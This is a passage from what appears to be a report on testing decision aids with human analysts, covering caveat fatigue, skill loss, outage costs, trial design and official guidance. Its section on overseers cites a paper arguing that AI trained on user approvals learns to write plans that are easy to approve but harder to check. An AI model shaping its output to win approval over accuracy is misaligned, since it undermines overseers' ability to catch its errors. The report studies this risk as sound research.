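Some caveats do change people's behavior. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024), 545 people in the United States read transcripts of a 1950s television game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. Participants guessed who was telling the truth in five transcripts, then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. The AI was right in one, two or three of the five, depending on the group. Half the participants learned its accuracy before deciding whether to switch.

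The weakest AI was right 20% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. Accuracy fell from 30.1% to 25.5% among people who didn't know this, but only from 25.5% to 25.1% among people who did. Those who knew also switched less often, in 14% of cases compared with 22%.

People who were told the AI's accuracy ended up about as good at detecting truths as people who weren't. The recovery in truth detection that Bhattacharya and colleagues report is relative to each group's own first guesses, and the informed group happened to start lower. The AI that was right 40% of the time gives a more direct comparison. People who knew its accuracy finished at 44.0%, significantly above the 37.5% of those who didn't, although about two points of that gap existed before anyone saw the AI's guesses.

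The disclosure seems to have worked because it told participants something they didn't know. Those who weren't told the AI's accuracy expected it to be right about 60% of the time, whichever AI they had. When the true figure was 60%, telling people made no significant difference to how often they switched or how well they did. The disclosure was also a specific number, shown just before each decision in an experiment that took about half an hour. An analyst who has seen the same number for a year already knows it, so repeating it may have no effect.

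### Testing for caveat fatigue

A test of caveat fatigue has to run over several sessions, preferably on different days, because attention partly recovers overnight. In each session, analysts work through summaries with known errors, some of which carry a note, while software logs which original reports they open. The useful measure is the gap between the share of flagged summaries they check and the share of unflagged ones. An analyst's record might develop in either of two ways:

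| | Flagged summaries checked | Unflagged summaries checked | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First session | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| Tenth session, caveat fatigue | 35% | 30% | 5 points |
| Tenth session, less checking overall | 55% | 5% | 50 points |

In the last row, the analyst checks less of everything but still follows the note. A tester who recorded only flagged summaries would mistake the overall drop in checking for caveat fatigue.

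The tester should also vary how often the note appears, for example on 20% of summaries for one group and 60% for another. But this changes how likely a flagged summary is to be wrong. If a note on 60 of 100 summaries covers eight of the ten errors, only 13% of the flagged summaries are wrong, compared with 30% when the note is on 20. Under the assumptions in the earlier example, checking would no longer be worthwhile, and analysts would be right to ignore the note.

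To test whether analysts ignore a warning out of habit or for good reason, the tester can keep the informative warning on the same 20% of summaries for both groups and add routine notices in the same style to the other summaries for one group. The warning is then equally informative for both. If the gap in checking between summaries with and without the warning shrinks faster in the group with the extra notices, those notices are the likely cause. In the last session, the tester can change the warning's colour and position but not its meaning. If analysts go back to checking the flagged summaries, they had probably stopped noticing the warning. If they don't, they may have noticed it all along and decided it wasn't worth following.

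## Loss of manual skill

Skill loss means that a person does a task less well without an AI aid after a period of working with it. An analyst who no longer opens the original reports, for example, stops practising how to read them. If the aid breaks down after a year, she may do the job worse than she did before she had it.

Skill loss affects safety in two ways. When the aid is unavailable, for example after a cyberattack, analysts have to keep working with only their own skill. A person who can't do the task is also worse at spotting the aid's mistakes while it is running. The online workers who checked emissions tables missed most of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. An analyst who has forgotten how to tell a missile launcher from a fuel truck will similarly have trouble noticing when the software confuses the two.

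### Loss, dip or never learned

Suppose three analysts take a test without the aid:

| Analyst | Before using the aid | First day without it | After a month without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost the skill | 85% | 75% | 76% |
| Had a temporary dip | 85% | 75% | 85% |
| Never acquired the skill | No score | 75% | 76% |

A single test can't distinguish analysts who have lost a manual skill from those who never acquired it, because they all score the same on the first day without the aid. Those who never acquired the skill joined the desk after the aid was introduced, and they are no more useful in an outage than those who lost it. They need teaching, whereas practice might be enough to restore a lost skill.

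The analyst whose performance dips temporarily may have got used to waiting for the aid to highlight something, and needs time to start searching again. If outages usually last two days, a dip that takes a week to pass does as much damage as a permanent loss.

Some lost skills don't matter, such as finding a document in a card index. A skill still matters if analysts would need it during an outage or to recognise the aid's errors, but this can be hard to judge in advance. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

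### Polish doctors on days without AI

The best-known evidence that AI erodes professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for and remove adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years of experience. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some dates and off on others, so the doctors continued to work both with and without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the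 introduction with those from the three months after, leaving out each clinic's first 100 after the introduction.

| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| After introduction | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After introduction | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result, and detection fell at all four clinics. But doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before, and the fall in the average number of adenomas per patient was not statistically significant.

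Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI help become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they used AI.

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the AI from other changes at the same time, and a good deal else changed at these clinics. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022. The clinics used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have worked faster. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that inspection time could strongly affect detection.

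The last row of the table is also odd. If the AI helped and nothing else had changed, detection with it should have been above the old 28.4%, but it was only 25.3%. The doctors may have lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or something unrelated to AI may have lowered detection on all days. The difference from 28.4% was not significant, so it could also be due to chance.

The two clinics with the highest rates at the start fell the most, by 8.4 and 12.1 points. Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to give way to more ordinary ones. On the other side, more of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, so one would have expected detection to rise. (The later patients were also slightly younger, which would lower it.)

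Clinics that hadn't adopted AI would have been a useful comparison, because the suspension affected the whole country. If their detection had dropped by four points over the same months, AI could account for only two points of the six-point drop.

If the drop is real, it also complicates trials of the aid. A trial that compared only days with and without AI after its introduction would find that AI raised detection by 2.9 points, even though detection with AI was 3.1 points lower than before anyone used it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit in published trials may likewise reflect a drop in doctors' unaided detection. Zhou replies that one would have to check in each trial whether the doctors working without AI had been using it at other times. A tester can avoid the problem by filling the person-alone arm with people who don't normally use the aid.

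Some doctors, including van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) in a letter about the study, see the result as "skill reallocation" rather than loss. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and give more attention to others, such as making sure they have seen the whole lining of the bowel. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is missing or wrong. That may be right, but the Polish data don't show whether the doctors got better at anything else. In their reply to this letter and other critics, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as hypothesis-generating.

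### Contrary results

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

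| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI's removal than before its introduction. This is less reassuring than the number of colonoscopies suggests. The result for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall to about 23%, a rise to about 31%, or anything in between. The AI hadn't measurably helped them, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The inexperienced doctors had well over a year to improve between the first phase and the last, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Like the Polish study, this one had no group that worked without AI throughout.

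Both results may be correct. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. Even if it is, the Polish figure is more relevant to analysts worried about outages, because they would have been using the aid until it failed.

Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years and also found no decline in their performance in colonoscopies without AI. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, notes that the study covered more than 4,700 matched cases, but that the research team included developers of the AI. Pedersen and colleagues add that doctors may get better over three years with or without AI.

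Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews research on doctors' use of AI. He bases his discussion of lost skill on the Polish study alone and classes it as a signal that needs confirmation. He chose the studies by himself and did not aim for a complete list, but his caution seems right. One study found a drop but had a serious confounding factor, and two others found no drop but could have missed a moderate one. All three concern spotting growths on a screen, which is only a small part of what analysts do.

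### Help that teaches and help that replaces

Beginners have less skill to lose, but an aid might stop them from learning. Shen and Tamkin tested this at the AI company Anthropic, in a randomised trial that Lenharo describes. They gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task. All of them could search the web and read instructions, and the researchers prompted half to use an AI assistant as well.

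In a quiz afterwards on what they had learned, the engineers with AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. Those with AI did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code. This is worrying because people who supervise an AI programmer have to find errors in code they didn't write. The trial was small and covered only one task, so it doesn't show what happens after months of work.

An AI can also help people learn. In *Tool and Tutor?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) taught 336 second-year medical students in China to recognise lung cancer on chest scans. After a lecture, every student watched a 25-minute lesson about real patients. In one version, the lecturer worked through an AI's annotations on ten scans, including its estimate of the chance of cancer. In the other, the same lecturer taught without AI. Half the students then judged 30 scans with the AI's help, and the other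 half judged them without it. Biopsies or three years of follow-up had established which 15 patients had cancer.

Students rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 10. They gained that many points if the answer was right and lost that many if it was wrong, so totals could range from −300 to 300. Among students who judged the scans on their own, those who had learned with AI scored about 22 points higher and were right more often.

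But the same students caught a smaller share of the cancers. Their gain came from raising fewer false alarms, which would not make up for missing more real threats at a warning desk. The lesson also did not teach students to catch the AI's mistakes. Among students who had the AI's help in the test, those who had learned with it rejected its wrong answers 65.5% of the time, compared with 66.7% for those who had not. They did reject fewer of its right answers (15.5%, compared with 22.8%).

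The coding assistant could do the reasoning that the quiz later tested. In the medical lesson, the AI provided worked examples and a specialist explained them, but the students still had to learn to make the diagnosis. This difference would explain the results, though the experiments also differed in subject, software and participants.

An experiment with logic puzzles gives the explanation some support. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved puzzles alone, then with AI help available on request, then alone again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the last round, and the weaker results were associated with help that replaced their own reasoning. Participants chose whether to ask for help, so some may have asked because they were already struggling.

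A cleaner experiment would give all trainee analysts the same aid, but let half of them see its answers only after committing to their own. A week later, everyone would take a test without the aid. If those who had committed first did better, the aid's timing would explain the difference.

### Arguments about analysts and overseers

Intelligence services have reason to worry that analysts will lose skills or never acquire them, but neither effect has yet been measured in their work. *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence* (Warren, Menthe and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report for the US Department of the Air Force, recommends a plan to limit the "potential atrophy" of analysts' sense-making skills, which include combining information from several kinds of intelligence to find and track targets. The plan could include data sets for training analysts to recognise useful material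 in real reporting.

Junior analysts also learn a good deal by arguing over their drafts with senior colleagues. If an AI coworker writes the first draft, as the CIA intends, there may be fewer of these arguments, and the junior analyst may never have to work out why one explanation is better than another. But a junior who spends less time formatting and translating may have more time to compare explanations and discuss them with colleagues. Which effect is larger depends on how a desk uses the time it saves.

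*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", extending Bainbridge's irony from control rooms to AI agents. These are programs that carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision. An overseer has to follow the agent's plan, judge each step as an expert would and foresee what might go wrong. But people who rely on AI spend less time looking for evidence and questioning claims, so they get worse at the skills oversight requires.

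They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI on users' approvals, so if tired overseers approve plans that read smoothly, the AI learns to produce plans that are easy to approve and harder to check properly.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people can adapt as fast as AI agents improve. Critics might answer that the effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns pages for people to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that people must authorise. They also cite users' reports of losing focus and recordings of reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with AI.

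This makes it plausible that overseeing an agent is hard, but it is weaker evidence that people lose the ability by doing it. Users' reports are a poor guide, given how badly the software developers in METR's study judged their own speed, and brain recordings during essay writing don't measure whether someone can find an agent's mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper with no new experiment. Studying an AI's output also made the medical students better at working alone in some respects, which complicates the claim. Whether oversight wears down a skill probably depends on whether the overseer still has to use it.

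### What an outage costs

Even a large loss of skill may be worth accepting. Suppose analysts judge 85% of cases correctly before a desk adopts an aid, and 95% with its help. After a year of relying on it, they would get only 75% right without it. If *m* is the share of cases for which the aid is missing:

average accuracy after adoption = 95% × (1 − *m*) + 75% × *m*

The desk's average falls below the original 85% only if the aid is missing more than half the time. If the aid were missing for one case in twenty, the average would be 94%.

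But outages may come at the worst moments. An enemy planning an attack has good reason to disable the desk's computers first. Suppose the desk makes 2,000 judgements a year, 100 of them in a crisis during which the aid is down:

| | Errors in 1,900 routine judgements | Errors in 100 crisis judgements | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adoption | 285 | 15 | 300 |
| After adoption | 95 | 25 | 120 |

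The desk makes 190 fewer routine errors and ten more errors in the crisis, so adoption does more harm than good only if a crisis error is, on average, more than 19 times as harmful as a routine one. That is plausible for a desk that exists to warn of attacks. The ten extra errors result from the skill loss, because analysts who had kept their original skill would still have made only 15 errors in the crisis.

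The calculation also assumes that accuracy with the aid stays at 95%. Suppose the aid is right in 92 cases out of 100, and analysts keep all its right answers and correct three of its eight errors. If they lose skill and correct only one, accuracy drops to 93%. Adoption then lowers average accuracy only if the aid is unavailable more than 44% of the time, which is still unlikely. The greater danger is that the extra errors occur while the aid seems to be working normally. They may also become more common in a crisis, when an opponent does things the aid has not encountered.

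### Testing without the aid

A desk's ordinary records won't reveal skill loss, because they only show what people do with the aid. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that two programmers can produce the same work with AI even though one has been learning from it and the other has let it replace practice. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a related gap in research, where controlled studies can measure learning only on a small scale, while records of AI use cover huge numbers of people but don't show what they learn.

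The obvious remedy is to test people without the aid from time to time. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose a simple measure:

drift = (later unaided score − earlier unaided score) / time between the tests

An analyst whose score drops from 85% to 75% in a year has a drift of −10 points a year. Di Santi and Florida tested their measures only in a computer simulation. Drift also has the same weakness as the Polish comparison, since a score can fall because this year's cases are harder or because the opponent has changed its methods.

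The tester therefore needs a comparison group that keeps up manual practice. Before the desk adopts the aid, all the analysts take a test without it. The tester then randomly assigns half of them to use the aid every day and the other half to work without it one day a week. Both groups take further unaided tests after three, six and twelve months, with fresh cases of similar difficulty and known answers. The results might look like this:

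| Group | Before adoption | After a year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the aid every day | 85% | 75% | −10 points |
| Keeps manual practice | 86% | 83% | −3 points |

Giving up manual practice has lowered scores by seven points. Both groups also lost three points, perhaps because the cases were harder or because one day a week is too little practice. Adding a group that never uses the aid would help to show which, if the desk can spare the people.

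Small desks will struggle to get a clear result. With 40 analysts in each group and 25 cases per test, the margin of error on those seven points is about five points either way. With ten analysts and ten cases, it is about 15, and the test could easily miss a serious loss. Desks could get more data by pooling their results or testing more often, but each test gives the analysts who use the aid every day some manual practice, which could hide the loss.

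To tell a loss of skill from a temporary dip, the tester can withdraw the aid for a month after the last test and then test again. If scores recover within days, the analysts had probably changed their habits but kept the skill. A slower recovery suggests that they are relearning it. The first-day score still applies when planning for short outages.

Unaided tests measure only whether people could cope in an outage. To find out whether they have become worse at catching the aid's mistakes, the tester can give both groups the same cases with the aid switched on and some wrong answers planted in its output. The groups might differ on one test and not the other. For example, an analyst may be slow to find launchers in an unmarked image but still recognise at once that the software has marked a fuel truck as one.

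New recruits need a fixed pass mark because they have no earlier score to compare against. A desk that tracks only decline would miss recruits who never learned to do the work.

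## How to design a test with real operators

Most of the tests described so far measure one failure at a time. An agency choosing a decision aid also needs to know whether its analysts make better judgements overall when they use it.

Suppose the warning desk's analysts sort their 1,000 reports a shift by hand, and a supplier offers an aid that labels each report "important" or "not important". The managers want to know whether to buy it.

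### What the result will decide

Before anyone collects data, the managers should write down what they would do after each possible result. They might agree to buy the aid if analysts find more of the important reports with it, unless the analysts also accept too many of its errors. An accepted error is a final judgement that repeats the aid's wrong answer. Analysts without the aid sometimes make the same mistake, so the tester compares both groups' scores on the same cases.

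The managers also have to say how many accepted errors would make them refuse the aid, because the test is worth running only if its result could change their decision. In this example, analysts without the aid make the same mistake in 10% of the cases that the aid gets wrong, and the managers would refuse the aid if analysts using it made that mistake in 20% or more of those cases.

### Operators, cases and right answers

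The operators should be people who will use the aid. They should include day and night staff, new and experienced operators, and both enthusiasts and sceptics about AI. A call for volunteers would probably attract too many enthusiasts. The supplier's staff shouldn't take part, because they already know how the aid behaves.

The test uses reports from past shifts, dated later than anything the developer used to train the aid. The supplier must not see them, and the US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the same rule for its independent test data. Analysts may remember how a famous crisis ended, so the tester leaves out reports about it or borrows reports from a desk that covers another region.

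Cases where the aid is wrong are especially valuable. When the aid is right, an analyst who checks carefully and one who copies the label give the same answer, so the tester can't tell them apart. The test still needs plenty of cases where the aid is right, to detect analysts who overturn correct answers.

The best wrong answers to use are mistakes the aid actually made when the tester ran it on old reports, since invented mistakes may be easier to spot. If the aid gives a number, the tester can instead draw the advice at random from values around the true one, as in the experiment where imagery analysts counted cars.

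Analysts who choose their own reading might never open the cases where the aid is wrong, so the test shift has two parts. In the first, analysts pick what to read from a normal stream of reports, and the tester counts how many important ones they find. In the second, everyone judges the same fixed set of reports, and the tester counts how many of the aid's errors they accept.

Three or more specialists can decide which reports were important by judging whether a competent commander would have wanted the information in each one at the time. Later events are a poor guide to importance, since a good warning may prevent an attack. The specialists work separately and don't see the aid's labels, because the labels could bias their answers towards the aid's and make it look better than it is.

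The tester finalizes the answer key before the first analyst starts. If the specialists can't agree on the answer for a report, the tester can leave it in the stream without scoring it. But the disputed reports are probably the hard ones, so if a test leaves many of them unscored, its results apply mainly to easy cases.

### Who works with the aid, and when

In a between-person design, a computer randomly assigns each analyst to work with or without the aid, keeping the groups balanced for experience. The aid-alone arm needs no analysts, because the tester can run the software on the same reports.

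In a crossover design, every analyst works both ways, so differences in skill between analysts largely cancel out. Four groups and two sets of reports are enough to balance the order:

| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| A | Set 1 without the aid | Set 2 with the aid |
| B | Set 1 with the aid | Set 2 without the aid |
| C | Set 2 without the aid | Set 1 with the aid |
| D | Set 2 with the aid | Set 1 without the aid |

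No analyst should see the same report twice. If the tester has too few reports to avoid reusing them, the gap between sessions has to be long enough for analysts to forget what they read. The Stanford X-ray experiment and the pathology experiment both left at least two weeks between sessions.

Habits can carry over from one session to the next even when the reports are new. After a day with the aid, analysts may do worse without it for a while. Some ordinary working days between sessions should help. But if analysts learn something lasting from the aid, such as which sources tend to be wrong, no gap will remove the effect, and a between-person design is safer. As a check, the tester can analyse the first session separately, because nobody has anything to carry over at that point.

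### How many analysts

The managers want to detect a rise in accepted errors from 10% to 20%. By convention, testers often ask for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, and 5% significance, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. The standard formula for two equal groups is:

cases per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 − 0.10)² ≈ 196

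The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the chosen significance and power. Only cases where the aid is wrong count towards the 196.

The formula assumes that all 196 judgements are independent, as they would be if 196 analysts judged one such case each. Several judgements by one analyst are less informative, because a careless analyst tends to be careless more than once. To allow for this, the tester multiplies the number of cases by

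1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the number of wrong-aid cases per analyst and ρ is the within-person correlation, a measure of how alike one analyst's judgements are. With a correlation of 0.05, the results are:

| Wrong-aid cases per analyst | Multiplier | Cases needed per group | Analysts needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 196 | 196 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 235 | 48 |
| 20 | 1.95 | 383 | 20 |

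Extra cases per analyst help less and less, and even with unlimited cases, each group would need about ten analysts. If the correlation were 0.2 and each analyst saw 20 cases, a group would need 48 analysts instead of 20, so the correlation is worth estimating in a small pilot.

With five wrong-aid cases in each condition, a crossover needs roughly 40 to 50 analysts in total, compared with 96 in the between-person design. About 40 are enough if the analysts who make the most mistakes alone also make the most with the aid.

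None of these figures accounts for differences between cases. If all the analysts see the same five wrong answers, the managers learn a lot about those five but little about the aid's other mistakes. Drawing each analyst's cases from a pool of fifty or more is better.

### The trouble with a realistic error rate

A good aid is seldom wrong, so an analyst has to work through many cases to meet enough errors. At the desk's usual pace of 2.4 minutes a report, the time adds up quickly:

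| Share of cases the aid gets wrong | To meet 5 errors | To meet 20 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 cases, 24 minutes | 40 cases, 1.6 hours |
| 10% | 50 cases, 2 hours | 200 cases, 8 hours |
| 1% | 500 cases, 20 hours | 2,000 cases, 80 hours |

The errors that analysts on a warning desk fear most are even rarer. Of every 1,000 reports, the aid in this report's first example failed to flag two that were important, so an analyst would have to judge 2,500 reports, about 100 hours' work, to encounter five such misses.

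If the aid is wrong about half the time, as it is in many experiments, analysts who notice so many errors will probably check more than they would in real work. The test will then underestimate how many errors they accept in real work.

As a compromise, the tester can hold a first session at the realistic error rate and a later one with many more errors. If analysts accept similar errors about equally often in both, the tester can combine the results. If they accept fewer in the second session, that session's result is too optimistic, and the managers should rely on the first, even though it will be rough. For example, if 48 analysts meet one error each and accept 20% of them, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way.

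### Training and the test shift

Analysts in the test should get the same training that the desk will later give everyone. The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, advises manufacturers to leave a gap of an hour to a day or more between training and testing, because people forget part of what they learn. The test should also use the same written description of the aid as the desk will, since descriptions affect how far people follow advice.

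Both groups get the same reports and the same amount of time. The reports arrive unevenly, as they do on a real shift, and the tester interrupts everyone at the same points with a phone call, a question from the commander or a handover. The FDA's 2016 guidance rules out asking people to think aloud during a final test, because they don't do so in normal use. The tester can interview them after the shift instead.

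The software records which reports the analysts open, how long they spend on them, what they finally decide and how confident they are. It shouldn't ask everyone for a first judgement before showing the aid's label, because asking can itself reduce how many of the aid's errors people accept, as it did for the trainee teachers. The tester should treat asking first as a separate workflow with its own group.

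With a few changes, the same test can look for particular failures:

| Failure | What the tester changes | What the tester measures |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Whether analysts see the aid's wrong answer | Rise in that same mistake when they see it |
| Anchoring | A high or low estimate from the aid, assigned at random | Difference in final estimates, as a share of the difference in advice |
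| Overload | The number of reports in a shift | Misses and false warnings at each load |
| Evidence hidden by ranking | The rank of one important report | Whether analysts open it, and how the final judgement changes |
| False confidence | Whether the aid used the analyst's own report or a separate one | Confidence compared with the share of judgements that are right |
| Caveat fatigue | The number of routine notices, over several sessions | Gap between checks of summaries with and without the real warning |
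| Skill loss | Whether analysts keep up manual practice | Change in scores on tests without the aid |

Changing all of these at once would take far more analysts than a desk has, so the desk should test for the one or two failures that would harm it most.

### Reading the results

The tester reports separately how often analysts keep the aid's right answers and how often they correct its wrong ones, along with how many important reports they miss and how many false warnings they send. As far as possible, the analysis includes everyone who started, because uneven dropout can bias the comparison, as it may have done in the editing experiment with intelligence staff.

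An aid can be harmful even if the test finds no statistically significant effect. Suppose 48 analysts in each group judge five cases in which the aid is wrong. Analysts without the aid make the same mistake as the aid in 24 of 240 judgements (10%), and those with it do so in 36 of 240 (15%). After allowing for correlation between each analyst's judgements, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of 1.5 percentage points with the aid to a rise of 11.5. The aid may do no harm, or it may do as much harm as the managers said they wouldn't accept, so they need more data.

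The aid will often help in one way and hurt in another. If analysts with the aid find two additional important reports per shift but send six additional false warnings, the aid is worth having only if missing an important report is more than three times as bad as sending a false warning. A commander can judge whether it is without knowing statistics.

### Testing after the desk buys the aid

A test before purchase covers one version of the aid, used by people who are new to it, but both the aid and its users will change. The desk can keep testing after purchase with seeded cases, such as reports of known importance that a tester adds to check a ranking.

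One seeded report per shift would raise the number of important reports from ten to at most eleven, an increase too small to change what analysts expect to find. If the desk works three shifts a day and each seed is a report the aid labels wrongly, the desk collects 90 judgements a month. About 86 are enough to detect a rise to 20% from a known rate of 10%, at the usual power and significance, if the judgements are close to independent.

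Seeding has its own dangers, and the worst would be that an analyst mistakes a real warning for a test. Analysts must therefore treat every report as real, and the desk must stop seeding in a crisis. The tester needs a sealed list of the seeds and a colleague on every shift who can withdraw them in time. Staff should know that seeding happens, but not when. Seeding also doesn't replace random checks of unread reports or regular sessions without the aid.

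A new model, a new screen or a new kind of source should prompt a fuller retest.

### A randomised trial in a courtroom

A desk could also run a trial during live work by showing analysts the aid's output for only a random part of that work. But what the tester can observe may then depend on what people decide. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) deals with the same problem in a US court.

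After an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to demand cash bail or release the person on a promise to return. If the judge demands bail, nobody finds out what the person would have done without it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Random assignment gets round part of it. In an invented example, a judge sees a risk score for 1,000 arrests and no score for another 1,000:

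| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released without bail, no new offence | 600 | 625 |
| Released without bail, new offence | 100 | 95 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 280 |

Nobody knows how many of the people given bail would have behaved well without it. But the cases that came with a score were chosen at random, so the number of people who would have behaved well should be about the same in both columns. With the score, the judge released 25 more of these people, so 25 fewer must have faced unnecessary bail. Five fewer people offended after release. The judge therefore made 30 fewer mistakes per 1,000 cases with the score, although the total number of mistakes in either column remains unknown.

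The method can also assess the software alone, even though the software never made a decision. The researchers know its recommendation in every case. Where it would have released someone who got cash bail, they don't know what would have happened, so they calculate the best and worst possible results. If even the software's best possible result is worse than the judge's, the judge is the better choice.

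The real score, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and nine facts about criminal history to predict whether someone will miss a court date, commit a crime or commit a violent crime. A formula turns these predictions into a recommendation. The judge saw the score when the first digit of the case number was even, according to *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, slides by team member Imai (2024). The trial assigned cases from mid-2017 to 2019.

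In 1,891 first arrests, the judge agreed with the recommendation 75.5% of the time after seeing it and 69.9% without seeing it. The recommendation therefore had some influence, but it did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions. Always following it would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge's own decisions did.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also calculated how the comparison changes with the weight given to each mistake. For missed court dates, the judge alone did better than the score alone if unnecessary bail is considered at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then misses a court date. At lower ratios, the data were inconclusive.

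These interim data come from one county, and the researchers present them as an illustration of the method. The score is a simple formula. The researchers also define a right decision only by what someone would do if released without bail, without considering whether bail would have prevented the offence.

Two of the method's assumptions would be hard to meet at a warning desk. The first is that the score affects the outcome only through the judge's decision, so the arrested person must not learn whether the judge saw it. Likewise, the commander would have to act on warnings without knowing whether the aid had contributed. The second is that seeing the score in one case does not affect the judge's decision in another, which the researchers made more plausible by using only first arrests. At the desk, ten reports may concern the same army, so randomising whole shifts would be safer, but it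 would make the trial much longer.

### What official guidance asks for

The Department of Defense manual, in force from December 2024, nearly requires a team test. Testers must evaluate the AI together with its users, including whether they can predict what it will do and can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. Testing continues after the system enters service. The department's companion *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the earlier tests during development.

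The manual specifies neither a minimum number of operators nor a comparison group without the AI, leaving both to the testers. It also excludes generative AI until suitable test procedures mature, so it doesn't cover tools that draft or summarise reports with a language model. The think tank CNAS (2025) has recommended that the department revise its measures as it learns, because technical measures of a system may not match its performance in operations.

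Medical-device guidance describes the tests in more detail. The FDA first finalised its guidance in 2016 and published the current edition, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), in August. The consultancy Research Collective reports that the revision updated definitions and paperwork but did not change the central framework. Under the 2016 text, manufacturers test the final design with representative users in realistic conditions, which may include distractions and several simultaneous alarms. The tests include rare situations in which a mistake could cause serious harm, and manufacturers record "close calls" as well as errors.

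The FDA recommended testing at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, based on a software study in which samples of 15 found at least 90% of the known problems. That number suits the FDA's purpose, which is to find design faults rather than measure error rates. If 15 analysts each see one wrong answer, the chance that at least one of them accepts it is 79% when analysts accept wrong answers 10% of the time, and 96% when they accept them 20% of the time. Fifteen people are therefore enough to reveal the problem, but far too few to show managers whether the rate has doubled.

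A separate document, FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), which took effect on 1 August, sets out how much of this evidence a manufacturer sends to the agency. At a public meeting on the guidance, officials gave the example of software that detects growths in the gut. If the manufacturer improves the detection algorithm but leaves the screen, users and labelling unchanged, it need only submit a conclusion and a short summary. Officials stressed that this concerns what manufacturers submit, not what they should test. An intelligence agency shouldn't copy this shortcut, because a new algorithm can make different errors, which doctors, in this example, may find harder to spot even on the same screen.

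### Objections to testing with people

The most common objection is probably that the test takes too much staff time. If 96 analysts each spend four hours in training and eight in the test, the desk loses about 1,150 hours, or 30 working weeks for one person, not counting the time of the specialists who write the answer key. That is a lot of time for an aid that a dozen people will use, but it is small for one that a whole service will use for years, if the result could change the decision to buy.

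Many desks don't have 96 analysts, but desks that do similar work can pool their staff. A single desk with 12 analysts can still run a crossover. If each analyst sees ten wrong answers in each condition, the desk could detect a rise in accepted errors from 10% to about 25–30%. It would miss smaller rises that still matter, but it could avoid buying a very bad aid.

People may take more care when they know they are being watched. Observing both groups equally doesn't fully solve this, because extra care might reduce accepted errors more in the group with the aid. Seeding ordinary work with cases that contain known errors helps check for this effect. If analysts accept 10% of the errors on the test day and 25% of comparable ones in ordinary work, the test underestimated how often they accept errors in ordinary work.

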